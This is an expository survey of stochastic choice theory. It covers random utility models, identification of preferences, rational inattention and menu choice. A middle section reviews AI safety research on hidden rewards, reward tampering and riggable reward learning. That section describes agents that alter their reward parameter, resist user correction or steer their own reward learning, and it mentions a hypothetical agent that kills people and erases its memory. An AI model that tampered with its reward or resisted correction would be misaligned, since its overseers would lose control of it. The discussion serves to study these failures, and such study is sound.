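The result extends only partly beyond expected utility. Lin considers preferences that allow Allais-type choices. Under disappointment aversion, which adds one number for how much a person minds getting less than the lottery seemed to be worth, the distribution is still identified. Under weighted expected utility, which lets some prizes count for more than their probability, it is identified with three prizes but not always with four or more. Under expected utility, a person's trade-off between prizes is the same at every lottery, so observing choices near one lottery is enough. With more general preferences, the trade-off can differ from lottery to lottery, so the observer may learn how trade-offs vary across people at each lottery without learning which trade-offs belong to the same person, as in the four-option example.

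### Whether a distribution of orderings is a preference

Even if the observer recovers the distribution, a critic can object that it doesn't say what the person prefers. Suppose the café's three orderings are the moods of one customer, who chooses coffee over tea 70% of the time, tea over water 70% of the time, and water over coffee 60% of the time. If "prefers" means "usually chooses", these preferences form a cycle, so no ordering represents them. The logit model has no such cycle, because the fixed parts v rank the options, but that ranking isn't obviously the person's preference either. On 27 mornings in a hundred, the lever player is better off declining, judged by that morning's utilities. Treating v as what the player truly wants and the shocks as noise would turn the model into one of choice errors.

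Defenders can reply that many questions don't require a single ordering. A planner who wants to forecast bus passengers needs only choice probabilities, and two distributions that imply the same probabilities on every menu give the same forecast. Rawat and Rust's main example is a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a lower one would do. The study estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the effects of other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

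Average welfare can also be calculated if the utilities are in common units. At the lever machine, the player would lose an average of 5.31 − 4 = 1.31 coins a morning if the lever were removed. The loss is zero on mornings when the player would have declined anyway, and averages 1.80 coins on the others. The calculation doesn't require knowing which mornings are which, but it does assume that the shocks are real tastes. If the 27 refusals in a hundred were slips, the player would average only 4.73 coins with the lever and would lose 0.73 without it.

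The common units are the weak point of this reply. Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem does not determine the scale of utility in each mood, just as doubling the payoffs of one of Harsanyi's types left everyone's behavior unchanged. But if 10 coins meant twice as much to the player when bold, the bold mornings should count double in the average. Measuring each mood's gains in coins gives a definite answer, but it assumes that a coin matters equally in every mood. Anyone who averages over the draws must therefore defend the same comparisons between moods that the fixed-utility view requires.

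## When the agent cannot see the random state, or can change it

Ma and Yu's agent sees each draw when the reward arrives, and Rust's agent sees its shocks before it acts. Neither agent can change the rule that turns a draw into a reward. Even if an agent can't see the draw, or can change the rule, a modeler can put the draw in the state, and the reward is still a fixed function of the state. But an agent that never sees the draw may be unable to learn which action is best, and an agent that can change the rule may gain more from changing it than from doing its task.

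### Rewards that the agent never sees

People often care about things they don't observe. In an example from Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), a woman in Dominica donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, but will usually never see the result. Kosoy shows that the best action can be impossible to learn in the obvious model of this situation, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the reward depends on the hidden state.

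Her example works like a two-lever machine that pays into an account the player can never check. The machine starts in a neutral state worth ½. From any state, one lever leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0. The player doesn't know which lever is which and thinks both possibilities are equally likely. Every pull looks and sounds the same.

The player can recover from any mistake here, because the good lever leads to the good state even from the bad one. The reward is a fixed function of the state rather than random, and the player may even know that function. But no observation favors either possibility, so the player can't learn which is true, however many times they pull the levers.

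A modeler might try to get rid of the hidden reward by replacing it with its expected value given the history h of actions and observations:

ER(h) = E[R(S) | h]

This is like replacing a random reward with its mean, except that the average also covers what the player doesn't know about the environment. In the example, ER is ½ after every history.

Replacing R with ER preserves expected utility for the same reason that replacing a random reward with its mean does. Under any policy, E[ER(hₙ)] = E[R(Sₙ)] at every step, so a player who only wants to choose well given their current beliefs can use ER.

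Bayesian regret measures how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment. It compares the agent with a reference agent that knows from the start which environment it is in:

regret = E[best expected return in the true environment] − E[the agent's expected return]

Both expectations are over the environments that the agent considers possible. With the original reward, the reference agent gets ½ at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a return of ½ + γ/(1 − γ). The player gets ½ on average at every step, for a return of ½/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, these returns are 9.5 and 5, so the regret is 4.5.

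With the replaced reward, every policy gets ½ at every step, so the reference agent's return is also 5 and the regret is 0. The reference agent knows which lever is good, but ER still calculates its reward as if it didn't. Someone who used ER to test a learning method would conclude that the player had nothing to learn. Kosoy also objects that a general-purpose learning algorithm may need far more computation with ER, because ER depends on the whole history and can be much more complicated than R.

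### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

The good and bad states of the two-lever machine have different rewards but no observable difference. To avoid this problem, Kosoy defines a state by its observable consequences. Her "instrumental state" lists the probability of each sequence of observations under each course of action, and two states with the same list count as one. The machine's good and bad states are therefore the same state and cannot have different rewards. Karni similarly treats faces of a die as one state when they have the same consequences for every action.

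A reward on instrumental states must also be affine, which means that for any two states μ and ν and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν)

To see why, suppose a hidden coin toss puts the machine in state μ or state ν. Until the player learns more, every prediction about the machine is the average of the predictions for μ and ν. The mixed state ½μ + ½ν gives the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish it from the lottery. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the lottery's value is the average of the two rewards, so any other value for the mixed state would again depend on something unobservable.

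This condition excludes some natural-sounding rewards. Suppose a player gets a single pull of one of two levers, and each lever either beeps or stays silent. The state is (p, q), where p and q are the probabilities that the left and right levers beep, so the possible states form a square. Consider a reward of 1 if the levers would respond alike and 0 if they would respond differently. The corners (1, 1) and (0, 0) are worth 1, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are worth 0. The center of the square is an even mixture of the first two corners and also of the last two, so an affine function would have to give it both values, which is impossible. The player can pull only one lever, so they can never find out whether the other would have responded the same way.

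Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous, so that two states that would behave differently only in the very distant future have nearly the same reward. She then proves that these rewards are exactly the ones that an experiment can estimate. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for the record it produces. The expected score of any experiment is a continuous affine function of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment whose individual scores all lie between −2 and 2.

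For example, if the reward is (p + q)/2, the player can toss a coin to choose a lever, then score 1 for a beep and 0 for silence. The expected score is ½p + ½q, as required. A single score is only an unbiased estimate of the reward, since the reward may be 0.5 while the score is always 0 or 1.

The estimate applies to the state at the start of the experiment, and the experiment may destroy that state. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants a closed box to contain paperclips. The agent shapes scrap metal in the box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but this also sets the machinery moving and ruins the shape. So the agent must experiment occasionally and otherwise keep the shutter closed, even though it then can't see the paperclips it wants.

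A reward can be hidden even when the state is fully visible. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the position, size and color of every ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it has to find out by experiment how much a gold ball weighs. The missing information is a fact about how the environment behaves. It is the same for all gold balls, so the robot doesn't have to weigh each one.

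Kosoy proves that an agent can learn in environments like this, with finitely many visible states and no irreversible mistakes. If the experiments take a bounded time on average and some technical conditions hold, the average regret per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1. It shrinks roughly like the cube root of 1 − γ, while the corresponding bound for visible rewards shrinks like the square root. For the machine with the unreadable account, the average regret per step is γ/2, which approaches ½.

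If rewards can depend only on observable consequences, an agent may be unable to value what happens after its own destruction. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that could save a person by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives only a blank observation after its destruction, all the possible worlds that follow are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward whether or not the person survives. Kosoy considers either allowing unobservable rewards, which gives up the guarantee of learning, or relying on an outside adviser for irreversible steps. The donor's preference is easier to accommodate because someone could check whether the people she wanted to help are alive.

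Kosoy also discusses rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the whole observable history. The agent can estimate these only if it remembers that history. She remarks that such a reward can make any policy optimal under any beliefs. For a policy that never randomizes, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes after that history, and 0 otherwise. We therefore learn nothing about an agent's goals from the fact that it maximizes some reward of this kind.

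### From utilities over worlds to rewards over histories

An agent can base its actions only on its history, even if it cares about parts of the world that the history doesn't reveal. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong asks when this limit makes a utility function over worlds equivalent to a reward function over histories. A world here covers everything that happens, including the agent's history.

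If the agent takes a known, finite number of steps, each kind of function can be turned into the other. To get a utility from a reward, add up the rewards along the history that the world contains. For the other direction, choose any policy π′ as a baseline, and let V(h) be the expected utility if the agent follows π′ after history h. The reward for a step is the change in this number:

R(hₜ) = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁)

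The rewards over n steps then add up to V(hₙ) − V(h₀). After the last step the agent has no more choices, so V(hₙ) is the expected utility given everything the agent has observed, whatever the baseline was. Since V(h₀) is a constant, the policies that maximize the total reward are the ones that maximize expected utility.

For example, suppose the lever machine hides its payment, but a bell rings after 80% of heads and 20% of tails. If the baseline is to pull, V(h₀) = 5, and the pull itself gives a reward of 0. A bell then raises the expected utility to 8, for a reward of 3, and silence lowers it to 2, for a reward of −3. Declining gives 4 coins and a reward of −1. Pulling therefore earns an average reward of 0, which is 1 more than declining. This matches the difference between the expected 5 coins from pulling and the 4 from declining, although the agent never sees the coins from the machine.

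With infinitely many steps, the equivalence is only partial. Every bounded reward with a discount gives a bounded utility. Conversely, a bounded utility can be written as a sum of discounted rewards if what the agent does after step n affects the utility less and less as n grows. Even then, the rewards may be unbounded, because they have to grow to offset the discount.

Armstrong's counterexample has two actions, *a* and *b*. The utility is 1 if the agent chooses *a* forever and 0 if it ever chooses *b*. Suppose the baseline is to choose *b* every time. Then V is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0. An agent that maximizes this reward has no reason to prefer one policy over another, although choosing *a* forever has a utility of 1.

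This failure depends partly on the baseline. If the baseline is to choose *a* every time, V stays at 1 until the first *b*, and the construction gives a single penalty at that point. To reproduce the utility exactly, the penalty must be larger the later it comes, to cancel the discount. No bounded reward would work, because with γ below 1, two runs that agree for a very long time have nearly the same return, but a single *b* lowers the utility by 1 however late it occurs.

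Other utilities cannot be represented by discounted rewards, even unbounded ones. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent chooses *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If rewards represented this utility, then from any point on, the running total of discounted rewards would approach one value if the agent chose only *a* and a lower value if it chose only *b*. An agent that switches actions whenever the total gets close to the value it is approaching chooses *a* infinitely often, so its utility is 1, but its total never converges.

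Armstrong notes that the equivalence also requires the agent to calculate V exactly, which real agents can't do. He suggests that a utility function is more useful in practice when a designer knows which final outcomes are good, and a reward function when the designer knows which next moves are good.

A reader of the post described an agent that kills everyone, replaces them with happier people and erases its own memory of doing so. Someone replied that erasing the memory would help only an agent that wants to *believe* expected utility is high. If utility depends on what actually happened, an agent that maximizes expected utility gains nothing from erasing its memory.

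### A reward parameter in the state

A similar distinction arises when the state contains something that sets the reward. Suppose an agent acts for three days, with no discounting, and a parameter θ stored in the environment determines how much each day's activity is worth. At first, a day of work is worth 1 and an idle day is worth 0. The agent can spend a day altering θ, which earns nothing but makes each later idle day worth 10.

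| | Work on all three days | Alter θ, then stay idle for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Each day scored by that day's parameter | 3 | 20 |
| Every day scored by the first day's parameter | 3 | 0 |

If Sₜ is what happens on day t and Θₜ is the parameter on that day, the first row is Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the second is Σ R(Sₜ; Θ₁). Both are fixed, deterministic functions of the complete record, so putting the parameter in the state does give the agent a fixed utility function. But the modeler still has to choose which one, and the choice determines whether the agent alters the parameter (first row) or works (second row).

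*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this choice in general. A standard agent maximizes the first sum. Alternatively, the agent on day k can score all its predictions by Θₖ, the parameter in force when it chooses. The paper credits this alternative to Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Even if the agent scores its plans by the present parameter, on day 2 it will use the parameter of day 2. Suppose the alteration takes no time, so the agent can alter θ on the first day while also working. An agent that predicts its own later behavior expects that if it alters θ, it will work once and then stay idle, which scores 1 by the present parameter. It therefore leaves θ alone and scores 3. An agent that plans as if it would keep following the present parameter expects a score of 3 either way, so it is indifferent to the alteration. Everitt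 and colleagues call the first kind of agent "TI-considering" and the second "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. An earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), describes the same difference. One agent predicts what follows if it adopts a policy today that something may change later, and the other predicts what follows if it keeps that policy forever.

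### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the three designs with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

Rₜ = Θ(diamond) · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) · (rocks in the goal area)

where each parameter is 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the parameters start out rewarding rocks. They switch sign when the agent steps on certain tiles, and they take their intended values when the agent visits the user.

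- The standard agent sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything.
- The TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the tiles, because any change would make its later self stop collecting rocks. It gathers rocks.
- The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. The user corrects it in passing, and it gathers diamonds.

The general analysis uses causal diagrams, which have arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to influence the parameter only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through the parameter to the reward it maximizes. Even with such a chain, the agent may have no reason to influence the parameter, because the arrows show only which effects are possible.

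For the standard agent, a causal chain runs from the action to the parameter to the reward. For the TI-considering agent, the only such chain runs through its own later actions, so its only reason to influence the parameter is to preserve it. For the TI-ignoring agent, no such chain exists. The conclusions about both TI agents assume that the parameter does not affect the rest of the environment, and that the reward depends on what happens in the environment and not on later parameters. The conclusion about the TI-considering agent also assumes that the parameter carries no information about how the environment will behave.

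The assumptions can easily fail. Suppose an employer can read θ and hires only agents whose θ favors work. Then θ affects the environment, and an agent that scores the future by its present θ may still gain by changing it. A TI-considering agent may also change θ just to see the user's reaction, if that reaction would reveal something useful.

A TI-considering agent protects its parameter from accidental damage but also resists correction, while a TI-ignoring agent accepts both. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on whether preventing damage or allowing correction matters more.

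They also point out that one can't identify tampering from an ordinary Markov decision process alone. If the tiles are just part of the state, the standard agent is solving the problem well. Its behavior counts as tampering only because someone has designated certain variables as the implementation of a reward function and intended the agent to leave them alone. This limits what state augmentation can do, because an enlarged state can record every draw and parameter without recording which changes to them would defeat the purpose of the task.

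### Learning a reward without steering the result

The agent might instead treat the right reward function as an unknown fact and learn about it while acting. Whether this removes the incentive to tamper depends on the learning process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever reward function the parent names. The banker reward is easier to obtain, so it yields 10, while the doctor reward yields 1.

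A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the complete history h. It is *uninfluenceable* if these probabilities come from a fixed link between environments μ and reward functions, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the expected reward function. The learned function, averaged over the histories that a policy might lead to, must be the same for every policy from any point in the history onward. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's choices can't change the expected result of learning about a fact that is already settled.

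Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the parents would say.

1. *Both parents would give the same answer, which is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor".* The process is uninfluenceable. The right career is a fact about the family, and either parent can reveal it.
2. *All four combinations of answers are equally likely.* The process is unriggable, since each parent names each career half of the time. But it isn't uninfluenceable. Consider a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of the banker reward, so this family would have to make that reward correct. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of the doctor reward, so the same family would have to make that one correct.
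3. *The mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor".* The process is riggable. The child chooses a reward function by choosing whom to ask.

Uninfluenceability is close to Savage's requirement that a state be outside the agent's control. When it holds, we can model uncertainty about the reward as uncertainty about the world, combined with a fixed utility function. In the third case, the parent's answer is a consequence of what the child does.

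Riggable processes can make an agent act against every reward it might adopt. Suppose that in the third case asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. But both a banker and a doctor would have been better off without that reduction. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, but that every riggable process leads to one under some relabeling of its reward functions.

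An agent can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black in a game of chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. The probability that it gets the reward function for a White win is ½ whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

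Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. For the second family case, they set the correct reward function to (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D when both parents would say "banker", where R_B and R_D are the banker and doctor rewards. When the parents would disagree, it is the average of R_B and R_D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers these two possibilities equally likely, so the expected reward function is R_B.

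The arithmetic works, but the fixed reward functions are strange, because nobody in the story thinks a child should be penalized for succeeding as a doctor when both parents recommend banking. The theorem guarantees only that some fixed link between environments and rewards gives the same behavior. It doesn't show that the child is learning a fact about their interests.

### Learning from what would have happened

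Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using what it would have concluded under some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that function. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own function. If it refers to what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so doesn't change which function it should maximize.

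Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move carries a penalty of 0.1. The mother is farther away than the father. The standard agent gives both reward functions equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother. The researchers also treated her answer as correct when they scored the results.

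| Agent's beliefs about the answers | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, correct reward | Counterfactual agent, correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and takes the wrong item whenever the parents disagree. In the third, it already knows what the mother would say but still walks over to ask her, because only an actual answer changes its reward function. In the fourth, it avoids both parents and goes for the money, since an answer would commit it to the doctor reward. The comparison somewhat favors the counterfactual agent, because the scoring uses the same measure that this agent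 maximizes. But the standard agent's visit in the third row is wasteful under both reward functions, since going directly to the money would be better.

Everitt and colleagues discuss the counterfactual method alongside direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximize the user's intended reward and treats what the user says as evidence about it. Under assumptions like the earlier ones, either kind of agent has reason to influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative. This incentive is often desirable, but it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

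Under direct learning, the agent can't alter the intended reward, but it never observes it either, so it can't learn from data alone how the user's statements relate to what the user wants. The designer has to specify that relationship in advance, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual method avoids this difficulty if the agent can learn how the user updates the reward function and if the user would update it in the same way under the fixed policy. But the agent may still ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand to prevent rigging.

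## Telling a hidden state, a changing taste and a choice error apart

Suppose someone has tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%, and an observer records only the drink. At least four kinds of person could produce this record.

- *A hidden state.* The person looks at the weather, which the observer didn't record, and has tea on cold mornings and coffee on warm ones. One fixed utility function covers both cases. On a cold morning tea is worth 10 and coffee 6, on a warm morning the values are reversed, and 70% of mornings are cold.
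- *A changing taste.* The person wakes up in a tea mood on 70% of mornings and in a coffee mood on the rest. The same four utilities apply, with moods in place of weather.
- *A choice error.* The person always prefers tea but orders coffee by mistake on 30% of mornings.
- *Deliberate randomization.* The person wants a mixture. Suppose that on one way of looking at it tea is worth 10 and coffee 0, on another tea is worth 4 and coffee 14, and the person cautiously goes by whichever is less favorable. Having tea with probability p is then worth the smaller of 10p and 14 − 10p. This is highest at p = 0.7, where it equals 7, compared with 4 for always having tea and 0 for always having coffee.

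If the mornings are independent, a record of k teas in n mornings has probability 0.7ᵏ·0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ under all four explanations, so watching for longer doesn't help to tell them apart. If they aren't independent, the order of the drinks might help. Cold spells last for days, so they would produce longer runs of tea than independent slips would. But moods can last for days too, so the runs alone wouldn't show whether weather or mood was responsible.

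Other kinds of data do better:

| Test | Hidden weather | Changing taste | Choice error | Deliberate randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the temperature | Drink follows it | No link, unless weather affects taste | No link | No link |
| Double what is at stake | No change | No change if all utilities double | Usually fewer errors | No change |
| Offer tea, or the same tea plus a coin | Always takes the coin | Always takes the coin | May miss the coin | Always takes the coin |
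| Ask again at once | Same answer | Same answer if the mood lasts | Answer may change | Answer may change |
| Offer bets on the weather | Bets and drinks move together | No link | No link | No link |
| Offer a choice of menu the night before | Pays to keep both drinks | Pays to keep both drinks | Pays nothing, or pays to remove coffee | May pay to keep both drinks |

### Bets on the hidden variable

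An observer who suspects that the weather affects a person's choices can measure the temperature. If the observer can't see what the person saw, bets can help. *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu 2016) studies a person with a fixed utility function who receives private information before choosing. The options are like Savage's acts, with payoffs that depend on a state of the world. The person forms a belief q about the state and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The choices look random to the observer, who doesn't see the information.

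For example, suppose the person sees a forecast each morning. On 70% of mornings it leaves them 90% sure that the day will be cold, and on the rest only 20% sure. Offer a choice between t coins and a ticket that pays 10 coins if the day turns out cold. If utility is the number of coins, the person takes the ticket when 10q is more than t:

| Certain payment t | How often the person takes the ticket |
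|---|---|
| below 2 | 100% |
| between 2 and 9 | 70% |
| above 9 | 0% |

The two jumps reveal both beliefs and how often each occurs. Lu proves that choices between pairs of options determine the whole distribution of beliefs, and the utility function up to scale and origin. If the person has tea on the mornings when they would take the ticket over 5 coins, and coffee on the others, their drink depends on something related to the weather. If their drink depends instead on moods that have nothing to do with the forecast, it won't predict which bets they take.

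Better information makes these choices look more random. With a perfect forecast, the person would be certain of cold on 69% of mornings and certain of warmth on the rest, so they would take the ticket 69% of the time at any price between 0 and 10, including prices at which they previously always gave the same answer. Lu shows that this greater spread characterizes a better-informed person in general. Errors, by contrast, usually become rarer as the person learns more about the options.

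An observer can also test a restriction of the model. A forecast doesn't help a person choose between 4 certain coins and a fair coin toss for 10, so someone with a fixed utility should always choose the same option, unless they are exactly indifferent. If the choice varies, something other than beliefs is changing. Lu's supplement to the article allows for this with a joint distribution over beliefs and tastes.

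### Higher stakes and the cost of attention

In the logit model, choice probabilities depend on the utility difference divided by the size of the noise. If a person chooses tea 70% of the time, this scaled difference is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If each choice counts for two cups, and the second is worth as much as the first, the difference doubles and tea's share rises to 84%. With three cups it is 93%. The share would stay at 70% for a person who slips 30% of the time whatever the stakes, and for the weather watcher.

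A rise to 84% could come from errors or from tastes that include a random shock of fixed size, because the same formula describes both. Such a shock matters less when the rest of the utility doubles. Raising the stakes therefore shows whether the noise grows with the payoffs, but not whether it comes from errors or tastes.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive a similar formula for someone who doesn't know how good each option is and finds it costly to learn. Each option i has a payoff vᵢ that depends on the state of the world. The person chooses what to find out, pays λ for each unit by which the information reduces the entropy of their beliefs, and then takes the option that looks best. This cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn that much. The resulting choice probabilities are

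P(i | v) = P⁰ᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

where P⁰ᵢ is the probability of choosing i averaged over all the states the person considers possible. If the options look alike beforehand, these averages are equal and the formula is ordinary logit. Otherwise, an option that looked good in advance keeps an advantage even when its true payoff is low. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, so the person pays more attention and makes better choices.

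In this model, a person's choices vary because of what they learn, while the value they place on each outcome stays fixed. A person who has coffee when tea would have been better has made a mistake in one sense, but may have been right not to spend more effort on the decision. They never pick an option that is worse in every state, because they know it is worse without investigating. Someone whose hand slips, however, may take the tea without the coin.

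Unlike the player in the ordinary logit model, they also treat duplicates, such as a second identical lever, as a single option.

Adding an option can even make another option more popular, which no random utility model allows. Here is an example from Matějka and McKay, adapted to the café. Tea is always worth 0.5. Coffee is worth 1 if today's beans are good and 0 if they are bad, and the person thinks there is a 25% chance that they are good. With λ = 0.5, checking the beans isn't worth the effort if that chance is below about 27%, so the person always has tea. The café then adds a bet that gains 5 if the beans are bad and loses 5 if they are good. Checking is now worth the effort, and a person who learns that the beans are good chooses coffee because it is worth more than tea. Coffee's share rises from 0 to about 25%.

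Without such a change in the menu or the person's initial beliefs, the two kinds of model can be impossible to tell apart. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any one set of initial beliefs, a rational inattention model with a suitable information cost reproduces the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive shocks.

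### Choosing a menu in advance

Suppose the person has to decide the night before which drinks will be available. Someone who will certainly prefer tea gains nothing from having coffee on the menu. Without coffee, the weather watcher would lose 4 on the 30% of mornings that are warm, so keeping it is worth 0.3·4 = 1.2. Keeping tea is worth 0.7·4 = 2.8. If these utilities are in coins, the weather watcher would pay up to those amounts. A person who always prefers tea by 4 but mistakenly chooses coffee on 30% of mornings would instead pay up to 1.2 to have coffee removed, provided they know about their mistakes.

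In 1979 David Kreps asked what an observer could infer from choices between menus alone. With one fixed ordering of the drinks, a menu is exactly as good as its best item, so {tea, coffee} can't be better than both {tea} and {coffee}. If the person says it is, they must expect that more than one ordering could apply. Kreps represented the value of a menu M as

W(M) = Σₛ max over x in M of U(x, s)

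where each s is a subjective state, something the person expects to know by the time they choose but that the observer never sees. For a finite set of options and a complete and transitive ranking of menus, such a representation exists if and only if two conditions hold. A larger menu is never worse, and if some extra options add nothing to a menu, they also add nothing to any larger menu that contains it.

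Many different lists of subjective states can produce the same ranking of menus. In 2001 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini reduced this ambiguity by using menus of lotteries. With an independence condition like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, the ranking of menus determines which preference orderings the person thinks they might have later. A more general version of their theory drops the condition that larger menus are never worse, so it can also describe someone who prefers a menu without coffee.

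The menu choices still don't determine the probabilities of the states, because we can infer only the product of each state's probability and the intensity of preference in that state. Paying 2.8 to keep tea and 1.2 to keep coffee fits a 70% chance of a tea morning with a gap of 4 in both states. It also fits even odds with a gap of 5.6 on tea mornings and 2.4 on coffee mornings, because ½·5.6 = 2.8 and ½·2.4 = 1.2.

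The record of drinks supplies the missing probabilities. David Ahn and Todd Sarver showed in 2013 that combining choices between menus with later choices from them identifies both the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities, if the person correctly anticipates their own choices. Since the person has tea on 70% of mornings, the gaps must both be 4. Someone with the same record who would pay 1.4 to keep tea and 1.2 to keep coffee has gaps of 2 and 4, so having the right drink matters twice as much on coffee mornings. Making this comparison requires a choice made before the mood is known, because choices made within each mood can't reveal it.

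Lu connects menus and choices even more directly for a person with private information. A menu's value is the area under the curve of how often the person takes something from it rather than t certain coins, plotted against t. The ticket on its own is worth 2·1 + 7·0.7 = 6.9 coins. Adding 5 certain coins to the menu raises its value to 5·1 + 4·0.7 = 7.8, so the option to take the 5 coins after seeing the forecast is worth 0.9 coins.

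An observer who has both kinds of data can also check whether the person's expectations are accurate. If someone pays for a large menu and then always orders the same drink, they expected to learn more than they did. Lu calls this prospective overconfidence.

### Where a hidden state and a changing taste can't be separated

The weather watcher and the moody person have the same table of four utilities, the same frequencies and the same reasons to pay for a larger menu. Both give the same answer when asked twice in quick succession, and neither leaves a free coin behind. Only the temperature record and bets on the weather distinguish them. Both tests work only if someone else can check the hidden variable. If the variable is a sore throat that only the person can feel, the observer can neither measure it nor settle a bet on it. A bet on "I will be in a tea mood" doesn't help, because the person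 can win it by ordering tea.

Even if a person's choice of drink matches the temperature perfectly, this may not show whether their taste changes. One person has always wanted warmth when it is cold and finds tea more warming. Another starts to like tea when the weather turns cold. Both have the utility function U(drink, weather), and the difference between them doesn't affect any choice considered so far.

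Bets are also harder to interpret when the state affects the value of the prize. Suppose a person thinks cold and warm days are equally likely, but a coin is worth twice as much on a cold day because of the heating bill. A ticket that pays 10 coins on a cold day is worth ½·2·10 = 10, and t certain coins are worth ½·2·t + ½·t = 1.5t. The person is indifferent between them at t = 6.67, as would be someone who values coins equally on both days and thinks the chance of cold is two thirds.

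Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that an observer can still separate beliefs from such state-dependent utilities by seeing the person choose under two information sources, one strictly more informative than the other. Comparing no forecast with a perfect one shows why this can work. With a perfect forecast, the person behaves as if certain of cold on half of days. A Bayesian's beliefs after a forecast must average to the belief before it, so the person's original belief in cold was ½. Since the person acted without a forecast as if that belief were two thirds, coins must be worth twice as much on cold days.

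This method recovers the utility for each state, but not why the utility differs between states. Because the heating bill is a fact about the world, a modeler would naturally keep one utility function over coins and warmth. If cold weather instead made the person more fond of money, most people would call that a change of taste. The choices are the same in both cases, so the modeler has to decide whether to call the utility function fixed on other grounds, such as what the person says about their reasons.

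### Asking the same question three times in a row

Weather and mood usually last longer than a few seconds, so if either one explains the variation, a person who is asked the same question again immediately should give the same answer. If the person instead slips 30% of the time, independently on each answer, three answers will include both drinks with probability 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³ = 63%. But an error that comes from weak evidence may repeat. In the drift diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead. If they don't gather more evidence when asked again, they will make the same mistake.

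Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, ran this test with 80 students in Los Angeles. The students chose between lotteries based on a simulated four-sided die with known odds. In one question, the first lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. The ten questions fell into three groups. In some, one lottery dominated the other, meaning it was at least as good for every payment level. In others, one lottery was clearly better but didn't dominate. In the "hard" questions, neither lottery was clearly better.

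In one part of the experiment, the questions came back several times with others in between, and nobody told the students that this would happen. In a later part, seven of the questions appeared three times in a row, and the students knew it. At the end, the computer picked one round at random from the two parts and paid for that round only, so a student couldn't build a balanced portfolio by choosing each lottery some of the time.

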